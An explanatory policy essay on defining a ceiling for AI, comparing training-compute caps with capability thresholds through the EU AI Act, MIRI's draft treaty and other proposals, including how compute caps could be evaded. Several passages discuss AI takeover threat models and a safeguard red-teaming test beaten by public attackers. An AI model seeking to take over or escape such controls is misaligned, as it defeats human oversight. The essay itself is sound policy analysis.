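# Defining a Ceiling on AI: Dangerous-Capability Thresholds or Limits on Training Inputs

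## What an AI ceiling is and the two ways to define one

An AI ceiling is a level that AI systems may not pass, at least for a time. Researchers, legislators and AI companies have proposed ceilings at many levels. Most of these proposals aim to stop short of systems that could do irreversible harm, and to use the time to learn how to make such systems safe. A ceiling can be defined in two ways. An *input limit* defines it by what goes into a system, above all the computing power used to train it. A *capability threshold* defines it by what the finished system can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon or automate AI research. Computing power is easy to count but tracks danger only loosely. Capability thresholds address the dangerous abilities people worry about, but nobody can test a model for those abilities before it exists.

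### Why stop near human level

Engineers usually learn to make a machine safe by watching earlier versions fail. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this stops working once an AI system is powerful enough to kill everyone. By then its developers must already have solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue goals that people can live with, because nobody would survive a mistake on this "first critical try". Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, places that try at the first moment when an AI could take over the world if it chose to. From then on, the system is no longer too weak to do so, and people are safe only if it does not choose to. Carlsmith adds that developers can still learn from smaller failures beforehand, and that people sometimes get hard things right the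 first time, such as the moon landing, after enough practice at lower stakes. But safety work takes time even if AI systems do most of it, as he argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, and a ceiling would provide some of that time. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, reports two reasons people give for setting the ceiling at human level rather than at AI's current level: AI is not catastrophically dangerous until later, and human-level systems will help with the safety research. He would pause as soon as possible, partly because a system that can speed up safety research can also speed up the building of stronger AI.

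"Human level" is not a single point on a scale. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes scoring a system on each faculty by the share of people the system outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. This gives each system ten scores. One system might beat the median person on all ten faculties, while another beats 99 percent of people on seven and falls below the median on three. Which of them is at human level depends on the definition. Dickens means an AI that does most jobs at least as well as skilled people, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

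Current models are uneven in this way. Mollick (2026) tried out a new Anthropic model in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* and judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but still well behind in some important areas. Later that month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) showed that leading models still fail some elementary tasks, even though their generation contributes to research mathematics. Several could not say how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them.

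This makes it hard to set a ceiling at "human level". A rule that applies only when a system matches people at everything would allow a system that outdoes every human hacker but is worse than people at counting mugs. A rule that applies at the first superhuman ability would have banned chess programs in the 1990s. Drafters need a more specific threshold, so they must name either the abilities that matter or a quantity that goes into training.

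### Ceilings and triggers

Many of the lines that governments and companies have drawn so far are *triggers* rather than ceilings. Crossing one brings duties, such as testing or reporting, but no ban. The European Union's AI Act sets a well-known trigger at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. (Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.) The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that line poses "systemic risk". Its provider has to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may still sell it. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to notify the government about models above 10^26 FLOP.

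Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) make the same distinction in *How to Catch a GPU* when they compare proposals for international agreements. A "strict" threshold forbids whatever lies above it, and a "regulated" threshold calls for a licence or monitoring. One proposal can contain both, and two of those they compare require a licence above 10^25 FLOP and forbid training above 10^27. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that companies have based their thresholds on capabilities, while regulators have used compute. A company threshold is typically a trigger that includes a pause, since the company may go ahead with a model above the threshold once it has put the right safeguards in place.

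The distinction between a trigger and a ceiling matters because a ceiling tolerates much less error. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a crude measure of risk should bring only light, provisional duties, and that burdensome, final ones call for a better measure. A harmless model that crosses a compute trigger undergoes some unnecessary tests, whereas a compute ceiling would prevent it from being built. On this reasoning, compute should serve as a trigger, an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Advocates of a compute ceiling have to answer that a better measure is no use if it arrives after the dangerous system does. Much of the disagreement over the two definitions is about how likely that is.

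### The two rules

An input rule on compute permits a training run if

C ≤ C*

where C is the total training compute of the run and C* is the cap. A capability rule permits a model if

k ≤ k*

where k is the model's measured score on a test for one named hazard, and k* is the highest score that the rule allows. A rule that covers several hazards needs a k* for each, and the model has to stay within all of them.

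C follows from the plan for a training run, so a developer can estimate it before any training starts. For a standard language model the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments that the model reads). The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the network makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

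6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is below the European threshold. Training the same model on twice as much text would bring the total to 1.26 × 10^25, which is above it.

An outsider can estimate roughly the same number from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, the run in the example would need about 33,000 of these chips for a week, or 3,300 for ten weeks. In practice it would need more, because chips rarely reach their rated speed. The company that owns the data centre can see activity on this scale without looking at the developer's code or data, so a regulator could check C through the owner. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves,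 with no independent technical means of verifying them.

C matters because of the *scaling laws*, a set of empirical regularities. As developers train models with more compute, the models' loss (a measure of how badly they predict data) falls. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler stress that each of these links is imperfect. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and on others an ability has seemed to appear suddenly while the loss declined smoothly. The risk from an ability depends on the world as much as on the model, for instance on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can absorb an attack. The link between compute and loss also shifts over time, because better training methods get more ability out of the same number of operations.

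A compute limit must also specify which compute counts. Developers build a model through *pretraining*, a long general stage on large amounts of data, followed by *post-training*, which shapes its skills and behaviour. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because the scaling laws they rely on describe that stage and partly because fine-tuning, a common kind of post-training, then usually took around 1 percent as much compute. Developers have since put far more compute into post-training, so that figure is out of date. Even in 2024, by the estimates Heim and Koessler cite, post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. In the example above, the formula counts 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the post-trained model could be as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

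Data is also an input. It enters the formula as a quantity, D, but a rule could also limit its content, for example by keeping certain virology papers out of the training set. Such a limit targets one hazard and leaves the model's general ability mostly unchanged.

Measuring k requires a *capability evaluation*, a test of whether a trained model has a given ability. Testers can also evaluate a partly trained model, but not one that is only planned. They need access to the model, which the developer controls. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to require access.

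The score depends heavily on *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers may fine-tune the model, give it tools, or let it try many times. A high score proves that the model has the ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers did not find it. If they underestimate a model's ability by some margin, the rule in effect permits true ability up to k* plus that margin. The score also depends on how successes are counted. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, the top five models scored 100 percent when one success in a family of four related prompts was enough, and 85.8 percent on average when they had to succeed consistently across the family. The lenient count is the relevant one for a pathogen recipe, where an attacker may need only one good answer, while strict scoring is more informative for a long covert operation that a single slip would expose.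 A rule that sets k* without saying how to compute k leaves much of the decision to the testers.

### Other kinds of threshold

Thresholds can be based on things other than compute and capability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes four kinds of threshold.

| Threshold | The line is on | In its favour | Against it |
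| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Computing resources used in training | Simple to understand and measure | Misses small models with harmful abilities, catches large harmless ones |
| Capability | A named ability, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen | Closer to the hazard than compute, easier to measure than risk | Can miss how people will use the system after release |
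| Risk | The likelihood and size of the harm | The most direct link to effects on society | Reliable estimates do not yet exist |
| Outcome | An intolerable outcome, with scenarios in which a model could uniquely enable it | Copes with abilities that have good and bad uses | Newer and less common |

The Forum prefers capability thresholds as a workable compromise and sees compute as an initial filter at best. This preference is convenient for its members, who write and test their own capability thresholds. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), written from a research centre, also gives capability thresholds the main role in decisions for now. It then discusses where to set them.

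One way to set a capability threshold is to start with the amount of harm society will tolerate and work backwards. Other industries set limits on risk. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For AI, a company or regulator would set a tolerable risk R* and build a risk model that maps the paths from a model's abilities to the harm. The ceiling k* is the highest level of ability k at which the estimated risk R(k) does not exceed R*.

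Suppose, using invented numbers, that society will accept an added chance of 1 in 10,000 per year of a successful biological attack, and that ten groups a year would attempt one with a model's help. The model can then raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 100,000, and k* is the test score that corresponds to that increase. If a hundred groups would try, the allowance falls to 1 in a million and k* falls with it, although the model is the same. The k* for takeover can also shift, because whether a system could seize power depends on how well the rest of the world can resist it, as Carlsmith points out. A k* that was right one year may therefore be wrong the next.

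Koessler and colleagues think the tolerable risk should inform k*, alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design. They would not rely on the calculation alone because AI has produced few incidents to learn from, researchers understand poorly why the systems fail, and a company that dislikes an answer can adjust its estimates until it gets a different one. Even a rough derivation is still useful. It can reveal that a company is accepting far more risk from cyberattacks than from biology. It also commits the company to a figure beforehand, which makes it harder to decide later that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies mostly asked whether an ability *could* cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was.

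One could derive C* the same way, by asking how much compute it takes to reach k*. This also requires estimating how compute turns into ability, and redoing that estimate whenever training methods improve.

### Five questions for any line

Whoever proposes a line, on inputs or on abilities, has five questions to answer.

1. When can someone check it? The check may come before training, during it, afterwards, or only after release. Once a dangerous model exists, a thief can copy it while the tests are still running.

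2. Who can check it? If only the developer can, everyone else has to take the developer's word, which rival states are unlikely to do. Compute is better placed here, but not if someone is hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and might miss smaller ones.

3. How closely does it track danger? *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pretraining compute as its example of a proxy that can go wrong. Tests can miss too, if they are too general: the same work warns that a system trained on specialised data might be dangerous in one area and still score poorly on broad benchmarks.

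4. How can a developer get round it? *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach frontier abilities while staying under a training-compute line, which it takes from work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a model that already exists, or let the model compute for longer when it answers. Getting round a capability test can be as simple as testing without much effort.

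5. What happens if the line is in the wrong place? A ceiling that is too low costs people useful systems until someone raises it. One that is too high could let through the very system it was there to stop, and on Yudkowsky's argument nobody would get to correct the number afterwards. Even the direction of a correction can be unclear. Heim and Koessler note that more efficient training is a reason to lower a compute threshold over time, and that evidence of models near the line posing little risk is a reason to raise it.

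## Treaty drafts that cap training compute

A compute cap in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to train above it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI, November 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Advocates of a cap have therefore tended to write it as a treaty. The paper's draft is one of the most detailed, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each would hold a veto. A technical body would track chips, monitor training runs and propose changes to the thresholds.

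The draft rests on four numbers:

- A training run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval, and inspectors may monitor it.
- Nobody may put more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training into an existing model.
- Nobody may train any model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must sit in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

To get approval for a training run, the developer must hand in all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give officials supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors must both be physically present, and each must agree in writing. The run may use only methods on an approved list. If the partly trained model shows worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause. So the draft also uses capability tests, but only on models below the ceiling.

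### Why compute, and why these numbers

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but they chose to limit compute because "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" a model's abilities before training. They consider testing after training too late, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which takes much more intrusive monitoring. The technical body would still test models in the monitored band, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and lower the thresholds if those models were more capable than expected.

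MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for a conservative cap because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and a cap that is too high could be disastrous. The 10^24 FLOP limit is a little below the compute used to train strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues expect models trained under the limit with 2025 methods to be safe, and they want a margin in case methods improve.

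The example model in the background section, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would use about six times the compute this cap allows. To comply, its developer could cut the training text from 15 trillion tokens to about 2.4 trillion, or shrink the model from 70 billion parameters to about 11 billion.

The post-training limit addresses existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and had published the weights (the trained parameters) of many of them for anyone to download. A treaty cannot recall those files, but it can still stop people from making large improvements to the models, which take a lot of hardware.

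The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists will not cross it by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless. The hardware threshold is 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, compares such a cluster to the equipment of a well-funded university lab. A lower hardware threshold would catch more cheating but be harder to enforce, because small clusters are difficult to find. Scher and colleagues expect even 16 to be a challenge, and say the technical body might have to lower the threshold to 8.

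### What sixteen chips can do

The hardware line and the training cap have to fit together. If a cluster that nobody watches could reach 10^24 FLOP in a few weeks, the cap would mean little. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. Suppose that the owner gets half of that in practice:

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

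Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. On either assumption, cheating with a small cluster is slow. At the 16-bit speed, training the model in the background example would take 16 chips 25 years.

The lower limits are less effective. The same cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, which Scher and colleagues accept, and 10^23 in under five months. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could download a strong open model and exceed the post-training limit within half a year.

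A cheater could also try to evade the cap by splitting a large run across many small clusters. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share fast network links or work on the same job. This makes that kind of evasion illegal, but enforcement still depends on detecting it.

### Finding and watching the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared treaty proposals, divide verification into three tasks for inspectors: tracking new chips, monitoring known chips and finding hidden ones.

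New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes a machine the process requires. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared facility. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

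For chips already in use, each state would have 120 days to gather its covered clusters into declared facilities, and would then update a register of them every 90 days. Officials would start with the largest sites and work down, using sales records, electricity data, satellite images and informants. The draft's appendix allows two years to find all clusters of between 16 and 100 chips, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline.

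Inside a declared facility, the owner keeps the chips and can go on running existing models. Inspectors use cameras and power measurements, and rerun some of the declared jobs to check the results. They can also limit the speed of the network between chips. Training needs much faster links than running a finished model does, so a cluster with slow cables can still run models but is nearly useless for training. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.

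Hidden chips are the weak point. The times in this table follow from the same assumptions as the four-year figure. The signs for the middle three sizes come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Hidden cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | What might give it away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | Enormous site and power supply |
| 10,000 | 2 days | Large water-cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size |
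| 1,000 | 23 days | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 8 months | Nothing distinctive outside; it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 4 years | Sales records or an informant |

A site with 1,000 chips looks like an ordinary commercial building and could break the cap in under a month. Public sources identify the owners of 15.7 million of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after further work, more than enough to fill such a site. They would not rule out a facility with 10,000 chips or more if a state were actively hiding it. Their analysis relies on open sources, and intelligence agencies may do better. The MIRI draft also lets the Executive Council, which includes the United States and China, order an inspection of a suspect site at 24 hours' notice, and it promises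 asylum to whistleblowers.

The cap's safety margin makes imperfect detection tolerable. A model trained with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP is illegal but probably harmless. If danger began at 10^26 FLOP, the hidden site with 1,000 chips would need more than six years to get there. But the margin shrinks as training methods improve.

### Why the draft also restricts research

AI systems gain ability from more compute and from better methods, so limiting only one still lets ability grow through the other. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to about two years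 of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that the cap would not restrict it.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips, new ways to manufacture them, and methods for training across scattered clusters. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, remains unrestricted. The technical body would decide which restricted topics to ban and which only to supervise.

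Chip tracking helps to enforce this. Researchers need hardware to try out a new training method at scale, and inspectors compare the code of every monitored run with the approved list. An unfamiliar technique in the code is evidence that somebody has done forbidden research. But chip tracking does not reveal a theory on paper or an experiment on 16 chips. To detect those, the draft relies on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They admit that a handful of people working on an unconventional approach with ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

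Restricting research is the most intrusive part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues say that doing so is "normally a bad idea". They would make an exception here because they see no other way to keep a compute cap effective for decades. The need for these restrictions is also a drawback of defining the ceiling by inputs. A capability threshold would not need to move each time somebody found a way to reach it with less compute, although more people could then reach it, and someone would have to test their models.

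### New methods and models that already exist

Scher and colleagues concede that their draft depends on AI development staying roughly as it was in 2025. The cap counts only training compute, so it misses the gains newer "reasoning" models get from computing for longer when they answer. An existing model can also improve after the treaty takes effect if someone finds a better way to prompt it. They think the draft would probably be enough if governments acted soon, but that delay could make it inadequate.

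The draft would let people keep using existing models, because in August 2025 none seemed able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If a model could do AI research by itself, a cap on training would no longer be enough. Such a model could use the hardware left available for running existing models to find the more efficient methods that the research ban is meant to prevent.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a co-author of the MIRI draft, explains how governments could lose the ability to impose a cap before they decide they want one. He argues that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A developer who deleted a dangerous model therefore could not prove to a rival state that every copy was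 gone, and inspectors would have to watch every cluster big enough to run it.

Barnett sorts the ways to lose control by how hard they are to undo. A state that refuses inspections can change its mind. Chips that have spread to thousands of owners, some through smuggling, are hard to recover. Governments can almost never reverse the publication of a more efficient training method or the release of a dangerous model. He wants them to begin with steps that are much less burdensome than a halt: registering existing chips, requiring new ones to report their location, encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keeping the number of chip producers small.

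He also wants developers to report their models' abilities so that governments know when to act. The compute cap can stop a training run without anyone testing the model, but the decision to introduce the cap depends on measuring how dangerous AI's capabilities have become. Barnett thinks current benchmarks measure this poorly and that nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance, so he would act before the evidence is clear. In August 2026 he thought AI systems were not yet catastrophically dangerous but could be soon.

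### Other caps, up to a thousand times higher

Treaty caps were proposed before the MIRI draft, and the best-known proposals set very different limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP, with regulation from 10^21. The ban covers developing, possessing and using systems above the limit. Read literally, this would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier and which MIRI lists as the first model above 10^25. The draft also bans human-level AI regardless of how much compute the system used, and describes the compute limit as an imperfect proxy.

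*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for a cap on training compute to keep AI from becoming too powerful, and a cap on the compute used to run it to keep it from working too fast for people to control. Koopmanschap and Barten list the training cap as 10^27 FLOP. They give the same figure for *A Narrow Path* (2025), a later proposal by Miotti and colleagues, and 10^25 FLOP for a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), who would also adjust the cap based on test results.

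| Proposal | Year | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licence, regulation or monitoring above (FLOP) | Speed banned above (FLOP per second) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti | 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 2025 | 10^24 (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 | none | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2025 | 10^25 | none listed | none listed | none listed |
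| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

A limit on computing speed sets a minimum time for reaching the training cap. Hardware running constantly at Aguirre's limit, equal to about 100,000 H100s, would reach 10^27 FLOP in four months. Hardware running at the limit in *A Narrow Path* would take more than three years, which would give a government much more time to notice and step in.

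The thousandfold gap comes partly from the drafters' different aims. Scher and colleagues want general AI to stop advancing before any system can automate AI research, so they set their cap just below the training compute of the strong models of their day. Aguirre wants to block systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but let companies keep building powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. His cap would have permitted even the largest training runs of 2025, which used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and runs twice that size. That makes sense only if the unacceptable danger lies beyond that year's frontier.

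The proposals also rely on their caps to different degrees. Aguirre would add strict liability for developers who combine the three properties and would require safety guarantees before anyone built the most capable systems. Those rules could still apply to a dangerous model trained with less than 10^27 FLOP. The MIRI draft relies mainly on its cap and research ban, so its cap needs a wider margin.

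The higher cap is easier to enforce. The hidden site with 1,000 chips, which breaks the MIRI cap in 23 days, would need 63 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A treaty at that level could focus on very large data centres, which are hard to hide. However, it would allow much more capable models, and the models it allows would become more capable every year as methods improve.

Miotti's two proposals illustrate that a cap reflects more than an estimate of danger. His 2023 draft predicted that the cap would have to come down as methods improved, but the 2025 proposal set it a thousand times higher. AI had not become less dangerous per operation in the meantime, so the change probably has more to do with how much existing technology the drafters were willing to forbid.

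### Too strict, too arbitrary, too costly

Dozens of models had passed 10^24 FLOP of training compute by 2025 without causing a catastrophe, which suggests that the MIRI cap is stricter than it needs to be. Scher and colleagues reply that those models used the methods of their time, and that a later model trained with the same compute will be more capable, possibly much more. They also note that arms treaties have often set limits below existing levels. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

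Their reply is strongest if some banned research continues. If the ban worked perfectly, training methods would not improve, and the safety record of models trained with 10^25 FLOP would be a fair reason to raise the cap. The low cap in effect protects against failure of the treaty's research ban.

The numbers are also somewhat arbitrary, and Scher and colleagues call them guesses. A definite figure still prevents arguments over what a vaguer rule means. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The comparison is imperfect because kilotons measure the explosion itself, while FLOP measure an input to training. A limit on the uranium in a bomb would be a closer match, and it too would need revising as designers learned to get more explosive power from the same amount. The MIRI draft lets the head of the technical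 body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

The team acknowledges several drawbacks: lost benefits from better AI, losses for industry and investors, the end of the American lead, and the risk that inspections leak secrets. To limit the damage, the draft keeps existing models available and allows exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But much of AI's value now comes from general-purpose models, which would stop improving. A company with a harmless project would also need the consent of both a Chinese and an American inspector.

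Whether such a treaty is justified depends mainly on the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify it, since governments already impose strict controls on nuclear plants for far smaller risks. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million could accept all of their technical claims and still reject the treaty. Scher and colleagues also address the concern that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They think superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater threat to freedom, and that limits on official powers could reduce the danger from the treaty.

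### When a cap should end

A temporary cap on training compute needs conditions for lifting it. These are hard to write because no number of operations marks the point where lifting the cap becomes safe, so the conditions have to be based on something else. Miotti would let an international agency lift the cap once there is compelling evidence that the agency can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including a record of solved alignment problems over several years, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They think this could take decades. Their treaty has no end date, and any change requires the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the cap in place indefinitely. A state may leave with 12 months' notice, but has to give up its large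 AI clusters or make them permanently unusable.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looks for models in past treaties on weapons, warships and the environment. None includes a condition for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how long the treaty lasts and how a state may leave. He then compares possible conditions for raising a compute cap by four standards, in order of importance: whether the condition tracks the real risk, whether it leaves states enough freedom that they would sign, whether everyone can tell it has been met, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar.

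The conditions that are easy to check tend to be poor measures of risk. Everyone can see when five years have passed, but the date isn't evidence of safety, and developers could spend the time preparing to race when the cap expires. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence about systems more powerful than any used during it. Someone who wanted the cap to stay could also cause an accident on purpose.

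Progress in safety tracks the risk better but is harder to define. Finke considers requiring a capable model that produces no harmful output when skilled attackers try to provoke it. In one such test, attackers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people completed all ten within five days. A treaty that used the first test as its condition would have come close to certifying that system.

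Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out what safety progress to require. If states could not agree on its proposal, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw with four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. The notice period would let members respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

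Under the MIRI draft, disagreement keeps the cap in place, which is safer if alignment is as hard as its authors believe. Finke's plan guards against keeping the cap too long, but a lasting disagreement could end it while the risk remained. His plan also requires less of the states that sign, so more states might join. Scher and colleagues say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

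Finke thinks banning dangerous abilities directly could avoid the problem. A treaty that prohibited systems able to copy themselves and survive without human help, for example, would not have to expire when safety research succeeded, because it would never have covered the safe systems. He still prefers a compute cap with conditions for raising it, because a ban would first require a definition of each forbidden ability that a determined developer could not evade, and he knows of none.

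## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold by capability and uses training compute as a proxy. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act leaves the European Commission, the EU's executive, to specify how to test for these capabilities. In the meantime, it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

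Crossing the line places duties on a company but does not bar it from building the model. The company must protect the model against theft, in addition to the testing, risk reduction and incident reports mentioned earlier. These duties apply to models put on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so a company that kept its strongest model for its own research might escape these rules. A ceiling meant to prevent AI research automation would have to cover such models, because the dangerous use would take place inside the company.

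### From notification to designation

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act and will enforce it. A developer should estimate the total compute before the main pretraining run starts. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the line or will cross it. The developer of the earlier example, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 30 trillion tokens, would report 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain the estimate. If the estimate falls below the line, the developer has to keep counting compute through post-training and after release, since further training could take the model over it.

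The developer can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception. It bears the burden of proving that the model does not match the most advanced ones, using benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. A highly capable model belongs in the class even if it has good safeguards, though these count towards the developer's duty to reduce risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the developer has to notify it again if the facts change substantially.

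The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), which include benchmark results, autonomy, the tools a model can use and its number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

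Designation is meant for models like DeepSeek's R1. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named R1 among the frontier models of March 2025. DeepSeek built it on V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a third of the EU's line. A rule based on compute alone would probably have missed it. But designation depends on evidence about what a model can do or how widely people use it, so it will usually come after training.

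### What counts as training compute

The European Commission counts all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, including post-training and the production of synthetic data (training examples that another model writes), whereas Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If it builds a model from existing weights, the compute behind those weights counts too, which closes two of the loopholes listed in the background section: reusing parts of existing models and enlarging an old one. The total still excludes the extra compute used when a model is given longer to answer.

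The Commission does not count compute that adds nothing directly to the model, such as compute used for safety tests and failed experiments. It also does not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, because developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text.

A more consequential exclusion concerns *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The compute that trained the larger model does not count. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters, itself trained with 10^26 FLOP, writes a trillion tokens of training text. That takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. A new model with 30 billion parameters then trains on the text:

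6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The new model's total is about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the line, although its abilities derive from a model ten times above the line. If the larger model is on the EU market, its owner has to meet the duties for it. If the owner keeps it in-house, the Commission may not hear about either model.

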